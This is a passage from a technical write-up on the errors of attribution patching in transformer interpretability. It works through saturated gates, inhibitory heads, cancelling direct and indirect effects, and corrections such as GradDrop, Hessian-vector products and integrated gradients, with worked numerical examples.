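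When the gate is closed, the derivative $\partial h/\partial u = \text{SiLU}(g)$ is slightly negative, so a rise in $u$ lowers the unit's value $h$. If the unit's output vector points roughly the same way as $v$, the change in its output then opposes the change it read. Each such unit contributes very little, but a layer has thousands of them.

This is partly reassuring for AtP, because the opposition also appears when the researchers remove a layer's whole contribution, not just when they nudge the input slightly. A negative gradient through closed gates is therefore often correct. It becomes an error when the patch opens the gates, because a unit with the same weights and an open gate reinforces what it reads. The study didn't test attribution patching, so it doesn't show how often a typical patch opens the gates.

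### An inhibitor that works is hard to see

Suppose that other components push a unit's input up to 3 and an attention head subtracts 6, so the input is −3 and the unit is off. Suppose also that the metric rises by 1 for each increase of 1 in the unit's activation. The head is then inhibitory, because it suppresses a unit that would have favoured the right answer. In the source run, the head writes nothing, so patching in its output from that run raises the unit's input from −3 to 3. The metric rises by exactly 3 with any of the three activation functions.

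AtP's estimates are 0 for ReLU, −0.07 for GELU and −0.53 for SiLU, so the head looks irrelevant or slightly helpful. If the unit lowered the metric instead, all the signs would reverse, and a head that the right answer depends on would look irrelevant or slightly inhibitory.

The size of the error depends on how strongly the head suppresses the unit. Here is the same example with SiLU and four different heads (again an illustration):

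| Head subtracts | Unit's input in base run | Exact effect of removing the head's output | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | +2.13 | +1.86 |
| 4 | −1 | +3.13 | +0.29 |
| 6 | −3 | +3.00 | −0.53 |
| 10 | −7 | +2.86 | −0.05 |

AtP gives a good estimate only for the head that is too weak to switch the unit off. The other three heads have larger exact effects, and their estimates are far too small, of the wrong sign, or both. These estimates fail because the heads hold the unit off, where its slope is uninformative. Once the unit is off, more suppression hardly changes the exact effect, which depends mostly on how hard the other components push the unit up. The base-run gradient contains almost no information about that push.

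Now suppose we take the gradient on the other run, so that the base run is the one in which the head writes nothing, and patch in the head's −6. If the other components still push the unit to 3, the unit is on and the slope is about 1. With SiLU, the estimated effect is −6.53 and the exact effect is −3.00. The estimate is about twice as large as it should be, but it has the right sign and would put the head high on the list for verification.

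But the two prompts may also differ in what pushes the unit's input up. If the other components leave the input at −1 in the new base run, patching in the head's output moves it from −1 to −7. Because the unit is already off, the exact effect is only +0.26, while the estimate is −0.43. In that case, neither run's gradient reveals the effect of 3.00 that exact patching finds in the original direction.

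Reversing the direction helps when the prompt without the inhibition still contains whatever would switch the unit on. This is true of prompts that differ only in what triggers the inhibitor, but may not be true of prompts that differ in many ways. Trying both directions takes only one more backward pass. Neither direction helps if two heads each subtract 6, because removing one leaves the unit off, so even exact patching shows almost no effect.

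In a gated unit, whether AtP detects inhibition also depends on which factor the head suppresses. Suppose the gate is open at $g = 3$ and a head holds the linear factor $u$ at 0 when it would otherwise be 4. The unit's value is zero, just as with a closed gate, but its slope with respect to $u$ is 2.86. AtP therefore estimates the effect of removing the head at 11.43, which is exactly right. AtP can detect inhibition through the linear factor as long as the gate is open. If the head holds both $g$ and $u$ at zero, both partial derivatives are zero, and so is AtP's estimate.

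### Measuring a unit before or after its activation function

Researchers can avoid the error for the unit itself by measuring it after the activation function. For an ungated unit, replacing the input $z$ with its source value has the same exact effect as replacing the output $f(z)$ with its source value, because the rest of the computation is the same, but the estimates of that effect differ. Kramár and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use the value after the activation function because the metric is a more linear function of it.

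The gradient formula makes the reason clear. Let $r$ be the gradient of the metric with respect to the residual stream just after an MLP layer, $w_k$ the input weights of unit $k$, and $d_k$ its output vector. Leaving out normalisation,

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_k} = d_k \cdot r, \qquad \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_k} = f'(z_k)\,(d_k \cdot r)$$

The slope of the activation function appears only in AtP's expression for the unit's input. For the output, AtP multiplies $d_k \cdot r$ by the actual difference in output between the two runs, which the forward passes have already recorded. In the example with the head that subtracts 6, the unit's SiLU output goes from −0.14 to 2.86, and the estimate is exactly 3. This is the same idea as the QK fix, but it needs no extra computation. Zhang and Wang measured much smaller errors after the activation function than before it.

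A gated unit has four places to measure. The table uses the unit's value as the metric for the earlier case, where $g$ goes from −4 to 3 and $u$ goes from 0.5 to 4.

| What the patch replaces | Slope in base run | Exact effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate input $g$ | −0.03 | +1.46 | −0.18 |
| Gate value $\text{SiLU}(g)$ | 0.50 | +1.46 | +1.46 |
| Linear factor $u$ | −0.07 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
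| Unit's value $h$ | 1 | +11.47 | +11.47 |

Three of the four estimates are exact, but only the last measures the whole unit. Patching $u$ alone sends the new content through a closed gate, so even the exact effect is small and negative. Getting the unit's full effect requires measuring after the multiplication, as Arora and colleagues do in Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models.

Other researchers have chosen differently. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024) notes that neuron attribution in gated layers can use the gradient with respect to either factor, and uses the linear factor because it picked out better neurons. That gradient contains $\text{SiLU}(g)$, so units with closed gates get scores near zero. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further by treating the gate's value as a constant. This turns each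 gated layer into a linear map that reproduces its output exactly for the given prompt, but the map contains no information about what would open or close a gate.

### Components upstream of the unit

Moving the measurement past the activation function does nothing for the components that feed the unit. The gradient for anything that the MLP layer reads is

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial x} = r + \sum_k f'(z_k)\,(d_k \cdot r)\,w_k$$

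and every unit that is off still enters this sum with a slope close to zero or below it. In the running example, AtP correctly estimates the unit's effect at 3 and still gives the head that controls it −0.53. A researcher who builds a circuit from these numbers would include the unit and leave out the head that holds it off. When a unit has a large estimated effect but nothing upstream seems to account for it, the components that write to its input are good candidates for exact patching.

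In principle, one could repair the error locally by computing how far patching each earlier component moves each later unit's input, applying the activation function exactly, and multiplying the result by $d_k \cdot r$. In GPT-2 small, which has 3,072 units per layer, this requires calculations for about 2.9 million head-unit pairs at each token position, 78 times the roughly 37,000 unit inputs that an ordinary forward pass computes there. Even then, the repair would correct only the first unit on each path, not a later unit that the first switches on.

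Kramár and colleagues recommend plain AtP for MLP units when researchers average over many prompt pairs, and more generally for any place that isn't immediately before a nonlinear function. This advice is sound for ranking the units themselves, but not for attention heads whose main effect is to switch units on or off, even though a head's output isn't immediately before a nonlinear function either.

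### Few direct tests in gated models

Few studies test AtP inside gated units. Kramár and colleagues used the Pythia models, whose MLP units use GELU without a gate. Zhang and Wang measured units before the activation function only in GPT-2 and Pythia, which are also ungated. In their gated models, they patched attention heads and, for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the output of whole MLP layers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also patched whole MLP outputs in Qwen2 and Gemma 2. A layer's output is computed after its own gates have acted, so AtP's error there includes errors from gates in later layers but not from the layer's own, mixed with errors from attention and normalisation. Arora and colleagues work with individual gated units, but they judge the units' scores by how well whole circuits perform.

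The reversals and missing product terms above therefore follow from the formulas, but how often they occur in SwiGLU and GeGLU models is an open question. Testing this would take few extra measurements, because the exact effect of patching $g$ and $u$ together equals that of patching $h$. One set of exact patches to the units' values could check the estimates both before and after the multiplication.

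## Errors when a component's effects nearly cancel

AtP can also fail when no softmax is saturated and no unit is switched off. Many components change the output in one direction, and later layers counteract that change. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating the later layers' effect can bring the total estimate close to zero or reverse its sign.

### Direct and indirect effects

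The direct effect of a patch is the change in the metric when only the patched component's contribution to the final residual stream changes and all other components keep their base-run outputs. The indirect effect is the change in the metric caused by later components responding to the patched value. Activation patching measures the total effect, which combines the two. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) took these definitions from causal inference and applied them to language models.

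*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the direct effect $D$ by swapping the component's old output for its new one just before the final normalisation, after all the later layers have run. Subtracting $D$ from the total effect $\Delta$ gives the indirect effect $I$, so $\Delta = D + I$.

Only components at the last token position can have a direct effect, because the model makes its prediction there. A component at an earlier position can affect the prediction only through later attention heads.

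AtP estimates the direct effect of a small component well, because only the final normalisation and the metric come after the component's output. If the normalisation's scale stays fixed, the logits are a linear function of that output. The indirect effect passes through the softmaxes and activation functions of later layers, so most of the error should come from estimating it. This fits Zhang and Wang's finding that AtP's error comes mainly from the downstream network.

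### How a small error grows

In an invented example, a patch has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, so its total effect is +0.10. The component is inhibitory, so removing its output directly raises the metric by 1.00. Later components had been partly compensating for the inhibition, and when they stop, the metric falls by 0.90. The example assumes that AtP estimates the direct effect exactly and makes an error only in the indirect effect.

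| Error in the indirect part | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated total effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.90 | +0.10 |
| 10% too small | −0.81 | +0.19 |
| 10% too large | −0.99 | +0.01 |
| 15% too large | −1.035 | −0.035 |

An overstatement of 10% makes the total ten times too small. At 15% the sign flips, and the inhibitory component looks slightly helpful.

More generally, if later components cancel a fraction $c$ of the direct effect $D$, the total effect is $(1-c)D$. A relative error of $\varepsilon$ in the indirect part changes the estimated total by a fraction $-\varepsilon c/(1-c)$. The relative error stays the same size when $c$ is 0.5, but grows 9-fold at 0.9 and 99-fold at 0.99. The estimated total has the wrong sign once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $(1-c)/c$, which is 11% for $c = 0.9$.

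The direction of the error determines whether the result is a false negative. If the later response passes through a saturated softmax, AtP may miss the response entirely and estimate the total at +1.00, which is ten times too large, but verification would correct this. AtP misses the component only if it overstates the response, which happens when a later function is steep in the base run and levels off as its input moves toward the patched value. If the indirect effect is larger than the direct effect, AtP misses the component by understating the response. For example, with a direct effect of +0.90 and an indirect effect of −1.00, understating the response by 10% gives an estimate of zero.

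Cancellation causes no error in AtP if everything is linear. McGrath and colleagues give a toy model in which a later component subtracts exactly what an earlier one wrote. The earlier component's total effect is zero, and AtP would correctly estimate it as zero.

### Later components often oppose earlier ones

This matters for the study of suppression because components often oppose each other. In GPT-2 small's name task, Name Mover Heads copy the right name to the output, and the two Negative Name Mover Heads write against it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that the negative heads paid almost equal attention to the two names in the original prompt when their input from the Name Mover Heads was replaced with activations from prompts containing three unrelated names. The remaining differences in attention were 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. Patching a Name Mover Head should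 therefore lower the right name's logit by removing the head's own contribution, and raise it by weakening the suppression that the head triggered.

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head that directly contributes 0.5 to the right answer. Removing it lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, because later components make up the other 0.3. According to the same paper, removing a head with a negative direct effect should likewise raise the logit difference by less than the head's own output had lowered it.

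McGrath and colleagues measured how much later components compensate in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit, partly because another attention layer contributed more and partly because late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. At 70%, AtP would have to overstate this compensation by 43% to flip the sign of the estimated effect, so small errors can flip the sign only when cancellation is much higher than this average.

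Much of the opposition is present before any patching. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two MLP units carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. The study changed the signal in these units step by step, from its normal value to its value on the opposite statement, and measured how the contributions of 81 later directions (such as single MLP units) changed. Of these directions, 52 opposed the signal, 16 reinforced it, and 13 showed no reliable response. The study included only directions whose outputs relate to words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold for other components.

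The responses were close to straight lines, which suits AtP because a straight line has the same slope everywhere. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at two others with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. An error of that size would be harmless for most components, but in the invented example an 11% error is enough to reduce the estimate to zero. AtP's error could be larger, because it uses the slope at one end rather than a line fitted across the whole range.

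Adjacent layers can also partly cancel each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer writes candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit, but Dam and Gopalakrishnan found little sign of such selection. In the six models with the clearest cancellation, the next layer opposed a random vector of the same size 55% to 70% as strongly as it opposed the previous layer's actual output. Layers therefore seem to partly oppose almost anything the previous layer writes, though the cosine between two vectors does not measure how much of their effect on a particular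 metric cancels.

### How GradDrop separates the paths

Kramár and colleagues proposed a correction called GradDrop. For a model with $L$ layers it works like this:

1. Run both prompts and save the activations, as in ordinary AtP.
2. Pick a layer $\ell$ and run the backward pass with the gradient on that layer's output set to zero. The gradient still travels along the residual stream past the layer, but not through its heads and MLP units.
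3. Multiply each component's change in activation by its modified gradient. This gives an estimate $\hat\Delta_\ell(n)$ for every component $n$.
4. Repeat the last two steps for every other layer.
5. Average the absolute values of the $L$ estimates, and multiply by $L/(L-1)$.

The resulting score is

$$\hat{c}_{\text{GD}}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat\Delta_\ell(n)\right|$$

The estimate is always zero when $\ell$ is the component's own layer, because none of the component's influence can leave that layer. The rescaling is needed to account for this.

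Setting a layer's gradient to zero has the same effect on the estimate as holding that layer's output at its base-run value. The full gradient is a sum over all paths from a component to the output, each of which goes through some later layers and skips the others. Zeroing a layer's gradient removes every path through that layer from the sum. If the direct path and an opposing indirect path nearly cancel, zeroing the gradient of a layer on the indirect path leaves only the direct path, and the estimate becomes large.

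Suppose the component from the invented example is in a 12-layer model, its whole indirect effect goes through one later layer, and AtP overstates that effect by 10%. Dropping the later layer gives an estimate of +1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives zero, and dropping any of the other ten leaves the ordinary estimate of +0.01. The absolute values sum to 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives a score of 0.10, ten times the ordinary estimate.

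This score equals the exact effect only by coincidence. In a 36-layer model it would be 0.04, because the one informative estimate would be averaged with many more uninformative ones. GradDrop moves missed components up the ranking but does not measure their effects accurately. If the later layer cancelled the direct effect completely, the component would still score 0.09 in the 12-layer model despite a total effect of zero. Verification would remove this false positive. Kramár and colleagues also see some benefit in such scores, because exact patching gives low scores to components when later layers compensate for their loss.

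GradDrop needs $L$ extra backward passes but no extra forward passes, and reusing intermediate results reduces this to the equivalent of $(L+1)/2$ backward passes. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, GradDrop without this reuse adds the equivalent of about 96 forward passes, whereas an exact sweep over the model's heads on a 100-token prompt takes 120,000.

All $L$ estimates use slopes from the same base run, so GradDrop doesn't correct for saturation, and Kramár and colleagues combine it with the QK fix in a method called AtP\*. GradDrop also can't separate two opposing paths that go through different heads of the same layer, because dropping the layer removes both.

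### Evidence from three missed units

Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation caused the false negatives by dividing the size of each component's direct effect by the size of its total effect. A ratio well above one means that most of the direct effect cancels. For the three worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected among the MLP units of Pythia-12B, on the prompt about Barcelona, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median among components that have a direct effect was 0.77.

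The two high ratios fit the explanation well. At a ratio of 12.2, an error of 8% or 9% in the indirect part is enough to bring the estimate to zero. At 5.35, the error must be between 16% and 23%, depending on which part is larger. The unit with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so attribution patching must have missed it for another reason. Opposing indirect paths through different layers are a plausible cause, since GradDrop separates those as well. The two clear cases come from one model and one pair of prompts, so they show that the failure occurs but not how common it is.

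Averaging over many prompts makes GradDrop less useful. Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation depends heavily on the particular pair of prompts, which makes sense because the two parts must nearly match. Suppose that on a second pair the invented component has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.60, and AtP again overstates the indirect effect by 10%. The estimates for the two pairs are +0.01 and +0.34, which average 0.175, while the exact effects average 0.25. AtP therefore underestimates the effect by a factor of ten on the first pair, but by a factor of only 1.4 when the two pairs are averaged. Kramár and colleagues accordingly recommend AtP\* for single pairs of prompts, but leave GradDrop out when averaging over many.

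### The score has no sign

GradDrop averages absolute values, so its score can show that AtP missed a component but not whether the component promotes or suppresses the right answer. This seriously limits its use for studying inhibition. In the invented example, reversing all the signs would make the component helpful but leave its score unchanged.

Averaging the signed estimates would not solve the problem, because it gives the direct effect too much weight. For example, a component in a 12-layer model might have a direct effect of +0.90 and an indirect effect of −0.95 through one later layer, for a total effect of −0.05. Even if AtP estimates both parts perfectly, dropping the later layer gives +0.90, dropping the component's own layer gives zero, and dropping any of the other ten layers gives −0.05. The sum of these estimates divided by 11 is about +0.04, which has the wrong sign.

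The individual signed estimates can still show when the sign of the ordinary estimate is unreliable. If dropping one layer changes the sign of a component's estimate, that layer is on a path that opposes the others. One exact patch then gives the sign of the total effect. Researchers can also estimate each connection between components separately, which keeps the signs and makes opposing paths visible. Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out of their method for connections partly for this reason.

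## Curvature corrections and gradients averaged along the patch

The QK fix and GradDrop each address one cause of error in AtP. Other methods gather more information about how the metric changes along the patch, so they do not depend on the cause. Some correct for curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Others average the slope over several points between the base and source activations.

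### The error as curvature plus a remainder

Let $a$ be a component's activation in the base run, $\delta$ the change that the patch makes to it, and $M(a)$ the metric as a function of this activation alone. Zhang and Wang use a Taylor expansion to split AtP's error into two parts:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the entries of $a$, taken in the base run. The first term measures curvature in the direction of the patch, and $\Phi$ is the higher-order remainder. If $H$ changes by at most $L_3$ per unit of distance along the patch, then $|\Phi(\delta)| \le L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$. Doubling the length of a patch multiplies the curvature term by four and this bound by eight.

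The bound assumes a smooth metric. GELU, SiLU and the softmax are smooth, but ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so a patch that moves a unit's input across zero breaks the assumption. Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$ from the curvature at three points along each patch. The resulting bound held for 82% of the pairs of attention head and prompt in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Three points can miss the place where the curvature changes fastest, which would explain the failures.

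The Hessian covers everything between the component and the output. For an MLP unit with input $z$ and value $h = f(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = f''(z)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial h} + f'(z)^2\,\frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial h^2}$$

The first term comes from the unit's own activation function and the second from the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang found that the total curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as $|f''(z)|$ and almost uncorrelated with it ($r = 0.04$), and concluded that corrections based on local curvature cannot work. But this comparison leaves out the factor $\partial M/\partial h$, which differs widely between units, so the correlation could be low even if the first term made up most of the curvature. Their errors were also much smaller when they measured units after the activation function. The rest of the network is the same in both cases, so for MLP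 units the activation function must cause much of the error.

### Curvature from two backward passes

Computing $H$ in full would be wasteful, since the correction needs only one number from it. A Hessian-vector product (HVP) gives that number in three steps:

1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient $g = \nabla M$, and keep a record of the computation so that $g$ can itself be differentiated.
2. Multiply $g$ by $\delta$, which gives a single number, and run a second backward pass from that number. The result is the vector $H\delta$.
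3. Take the dot product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$, halve it, and add it to AtP's estimate:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{HVP}} = \hat\Delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

For all the components of Pythia-410M, this took Zhang and Wang 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for AtP. A timing this low depends on a shortcut that they describe, which handles every component in the same two backward passes and then reads off each component's share of the joint product. For component $i$, that share is

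$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i$$

The joint version includes the interaction of component $i$ with every other component, although activation patching changes only $i$. If two heads each lower the same attention score by 4, the joint version gives each head twice its own curvature term. If one head lowers the score by 4 and the other raises it by 4, the joint version gives both a curvature term of zero.

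Computing each component's own curvature term takes a separate second backward pass, which uses more compute than the single forward pass of an exact patch. The correction therefore uses less compute than exact patching only if many components share the passes, but then each component's term also includes its interactions with the others.

### A score for unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term as a warning. Their reliability score divides it by the first-order estimate:

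$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

Despite the score's name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. A score of 1 means that the correction is as large as the estimate and could cancel it. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting the estimates for components that score above a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 and trusting AtP for the rest.

The score approximates the relative error $|\Delta - \hat\Delta|/|\hat\Delta|$. How good the approximation is depends on the ratio of the bound on the remainder to the curvature term,

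$$\alpha = \frac{L_3\|\delta\|^3}{3\,|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, the relative error lies between $(1-\alpha)\tilde R$ and $(1+\alpha)\tilde R$. If $\alpha$ is larger, the score can be far too low.

This method handles near-cancellation well. In the earlier example, AtP estimated +0.01 for an exact effect of +0.10. If most of that error is curvature, the score is about 9 and the correction raises the estimate to about +0.10. The correction also keeps the sign, which GradDrop discards.

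Because the score divides by $\hat\Delta$, an unimportant component with an estimate near zero can also score highly. Ranking by score alone would therefore lead to measuring components that hardly matter. For estimates close to zero, Zhang and Wang recommend looking at the bound on the absolute error instead.

### Splitting the patch into smaller steps

When the remainder is large, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into $K$ equal steps and apply the correction at the start of each one. With $a_k = a + \tfrac{k}{K}\delta$, the multi-step estimate is

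$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla M(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_k)\,\delta\right]$$

Each step is $K$ times shorter than the whole patch, so the bound on its remainder is $K^3$ times smaller. Over all $K$ steps, the total remainder is at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/(6K^2)$. Doubling the number of steps cuts this bound to a quarter but doubles the compute, because each step needs a new forward pass and two backward passes.

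### The corrections on a saturated sigmoid

A single key's attention weight is a sigmoid function of its score advantage $u$, so the sigmoid shows how these methods deal with saturation. In this illustrative calculation, the metric is the attention weight itself:

| Patch | Exact | AtP | Score | One HVP step | Five HVP steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 | 4.0 | −0.098 | −0.920 |
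| −2 to 6 | +0.878 | +0.840 | 3.0 | +3.399 | +0.907 |
| 6 to −6 | −0.995 | −0.030 | 6.0 | −0.206 | −0.991 |
| 0 to 6 | +0.498 | +1.500 | 0.0 | +1.500 | +0.508 |

In the first row, the score of 4 correctly marks the estimate as unreliable, but one correction step barely helps. AtP's estimate is 45 times too small, and the correction makes it only five times larger. The reason is that curvature is small in a flat region too. With $p$ for the weight, the sigmoid's second derivative is

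$$\sigma''(u) = p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

When $p$ is close to one, the second derivative is almost exactly minus the slope, so the two shrink together as saturation deepens and their ratio stays the same. The score for a sigmoid is $|\delta|\,|1-2p|/2$, which for a saturated weight is about half the length of the patch. A patch of length 8 therefore scores about 4 whether the weight starts at 0.998 or at 0.999998. The actual relative error in the first row is 43, so the score greatly understates the error.

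Adding third and fourth derivatives at the base run would not solve this. The Taylor series of the sigmoid around 6 converges only for changes smaller than about 6.8, and this patch changes $u$ by 8.

The second row shows the opposite problem. AtP's estimate is within 5% of the exact effect, but the curve bends sharply upward at −2, and the correction extrapolates that bend over the whole patch, which makes the corrected estimate four times too large. In the last row, the score does not flag an estimate that is three times too large, because the sigmoid has no curvature at its steepest point.

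Five steps work well in all four rows. For the patch from 6 to −2, the error is 0.041 with five steps and 0.010 with ten, so doubling the steps reduces the error by about the predicted factor of four. The formal bound is looser and, with $L_3$ set to the sigmoid's largest third derivative, 1/8, allows an error of 10.7 for one step and 0.43 for five.

A single HVP step can also correct the sign of an estimate but leave its size far off. In the earlier example of a query patch with three tokens, AtP estimates +0.018 and the exact effect is −0.686. One step gives −0.008, which has the right sign but is about 86 times too small.

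### Averaging the gradient along the patch

Integrated gradients (IG) needs no second derivatives. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed it to divide a network's output among its input features, such as the pixels of an image. They motivate it with a flat region: the function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, but its gradient at 2 is zero. For one component inside a language model, the method averages the gradient over the straight line from the base activation to the source activation:

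$$\hat\Delta_{\text{IG}} = \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta)\cdot\delta\; dt$$

This integral equals the exact effect. If $g(t) = M(a+t\delta)$ is the metric after a fraction $t$ of the patch, then the integrand is $g'(t)$ by the chain rule, and the fundamental theorem of calculus gives $\int_0^1 g'(t)\,dt = g(1) - g(0) = \Delta$. The proof by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan also covers ReLU networks, because kinks at isolated points do not affect the integral.

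In practice, researchers approximate the integral by averaging the gradient over a limited number of points. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) uses ten equally spaced points that include the source activation but not the base activation. On the patch from 6 to −2, where the exact effect is −0.878, those points give −0.915, and the centres of ten equal segments give −0.881. Five HVP steps, which also use ten backward passes, give −0.920.

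For a single component, however, exact patching takes less compute than either method. It needs one forward pass, while ten-point IG needs ten forward and ten backward passes to approximate the same number. Zhang and Wang therefore use IG as a benchmark for accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so running ten-point IG on each head takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. For one of their tasks, this amounts to about 25 days on one GPU. Exact patching of the same heads takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt. The multi-step HVP also takes more compute than exact patching if it follows each component's patch separately.

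Marks and colleagues point out that components can share a pass if none of them depends on another, as with the heads of one layer. Sharing reduces the number of passes, which then grows with the number of steps times the number of layers and comes to 320 for the heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Sharing matters even more in their own work, which attributes effects to sparse autoencoder features, directions in activation space that a separate network learns to pick out. In the small model they study, each autoencoder has 32,768 features, and patching every feature exactly would take far longer than ten shared passes.

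If the components that share a pass all move together, the result is no longer exact for each of them, because the gradient for one head is taken at points where the other heads have moved too. The estimates add up to the effect of patching the whole group, but a single head's estimate includes part of its interactions with the others. Moving every component in the model at once takes even less compute but mixes in more interactions.

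### Why Integrated Hessians corrects too little

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply integrated gradients to its own output to measure how pairs of input features interact. Their method, Integrated Hessians, gives each pair of entries $i$ and $j$ the score

$$\Gamma_{ij} = \delta_i\,\delta_j \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\; H_{ij}(a + \alpha\beta\,\delta)\; d\alpha\, d\beta$$

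where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positions along the two averages. Suppose the Hessian is constant along the patch. The average of $\alpha\beta$ is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$, so the scores add up to $\tfrac14\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$. The Taylor formula needs $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$. As Zhang and Wang point out, adding these scores to AtP's estimate therefore makes only half of the required correction. They note that Integrated Hessians was designed to describe interactions, so this is not a mistake in the method.

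The full method avoids this shortfall because, when $i = j$, its score has an additional term containing the gradient averaged over the same points. For a constant Hessian, that term supplies AtP's estimate plus the missing $\tfrac14\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$. Janizek and colleagues prove that the scores add up to the exact change for any smooth function. On the sigmoid patched from 6 to −2, the full method gives the exact change, −0.878, while adding only the Hessian part to AtP's estimate gives −0.545. The latter is still much more accurate than one HVP step, because the integral includes curvature from the steep part of the curve.

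### Units that are switched off

MLP units are a harder case for curvature corrections. The next calculation takes a unit's input from −2 to 2 and uses the unit's value as the metric:

| Function | Exact | AtP | Score | One HVP step | Five HVP steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.00 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 1.60 |
| GELU | 2.00 | −0.34 | 2.5 | −1.20 | 2.00 |
| SiLU | 2.00 | −0.36 | 1.1 | +0.04 | 1.99 |

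For ReLU, the slope and the curvature are both exactly zero, so the score is zero divided by zero. Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite whenever the estimate is zero. Their procedure would therefore select this unit for correction and then add a correction of zero. The same convention selects every unit whose patch really has no effect, so it cannot distinguish those units from this one.

The remaining option is to evaluate points outside the flat region. Multi-step HVP and IG can do this because some of their points lie above zero, where the slope is 1. With $K$ steps, their error bound is proportional to $1/K$, instead of $1/K^2$ as for a smooth function, because the step containing the kink can be wrong by up to its own length. A single exact patch avoids the problem.

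Another option, suggested by Janizek and colleagues, is to replace ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation of it, without retraining the network. A parameter sets how sharply SoftPlus bends. At a sharpness of 1, AtP estimates +0.48 for the same patch, and one HVP step raises this to +1.32, against an exact change of 2. But SoftPlus then outputs 0.69 at an input of 0, where ReLU outputs 0, so the researcher is studying a noticeably different model. At a sharpness of 10, the two functions are much closer, but the slope of SoftPlus at −2 is about two billionths, so AtP's estimate is practically zero.

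GELU and SiLU are smooth, but the correction can make their sign errors worse. GELU curves downward at inputs below about −1.41 and SiLU at inputs below about −2.40. If a unit starts there and the patch switches it on, the slope and the curvature both predict that its output will fall. For the inhibitory head from the earlier example, which holds a SiLU unit at −3, the exact effect is +3.00 and AtP estimates −0.53. One HVP step changes the estimate to −1.11, which makes the head look about twice as helpful.

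The score is still useful here, since it is 1.1 for this head, well above the suggested threshold. Because a single step does so badly on units that are fully off, an exact patch is a better response to a high score than an HVP correction.

### One gradient at the midpoint

Where the gradient is taken can matter more than the order of the approximation. Tanyel and Ayvaz take it halfway between the base and source activations. Both ends of the patch are equally far from this midpoint, so the quadratic term changes the metric equally at both and cancels in the difference. The leading error is third-order, as with an HVP correction, but a quarter of the size. For the sigmoid patched from 6 to −2, one midpoint gradient gives −0.840, while one HVP step gives −0.098.

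The midpoint can be a poor choice. For the patch from 6 to −6, it falls on the steepest part of the curve and gives an estimate of −3.0, three times the exact effect. Like IG, it also takes a lot of compute, because each component needs its own forward and backward pass with that component at its midpoint.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also prove a relation between the errors of the two gradients. It applies to a mirrored set of prompts, which contains every pair a second time with base and source exchanged. Their metric is the logit of the source prompt's answer minus that of the base prompt's answer, so exchanging the prompts reverses its sign. Let $g(t)$ again be the metric along the patch. A pair and its mirror together give these estimates of the exact effect $\Delta$:

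$$B = \tfrac12\left[g'(0) + g'(1)\right], \qquad C = g'\!\left(\tfrac12\right)$$

$B$ is the average of the two AtP estimates and $C$ is the midpoint estimate. These are the trapezoid rule and the midpoint rule for the integral of $g'$, whose errors are well known. To leading order,

$$B - \Delta \approx \frac{g'''}{12}, \qquad C - \Delta \approx -\frac{g'''}{24}$$

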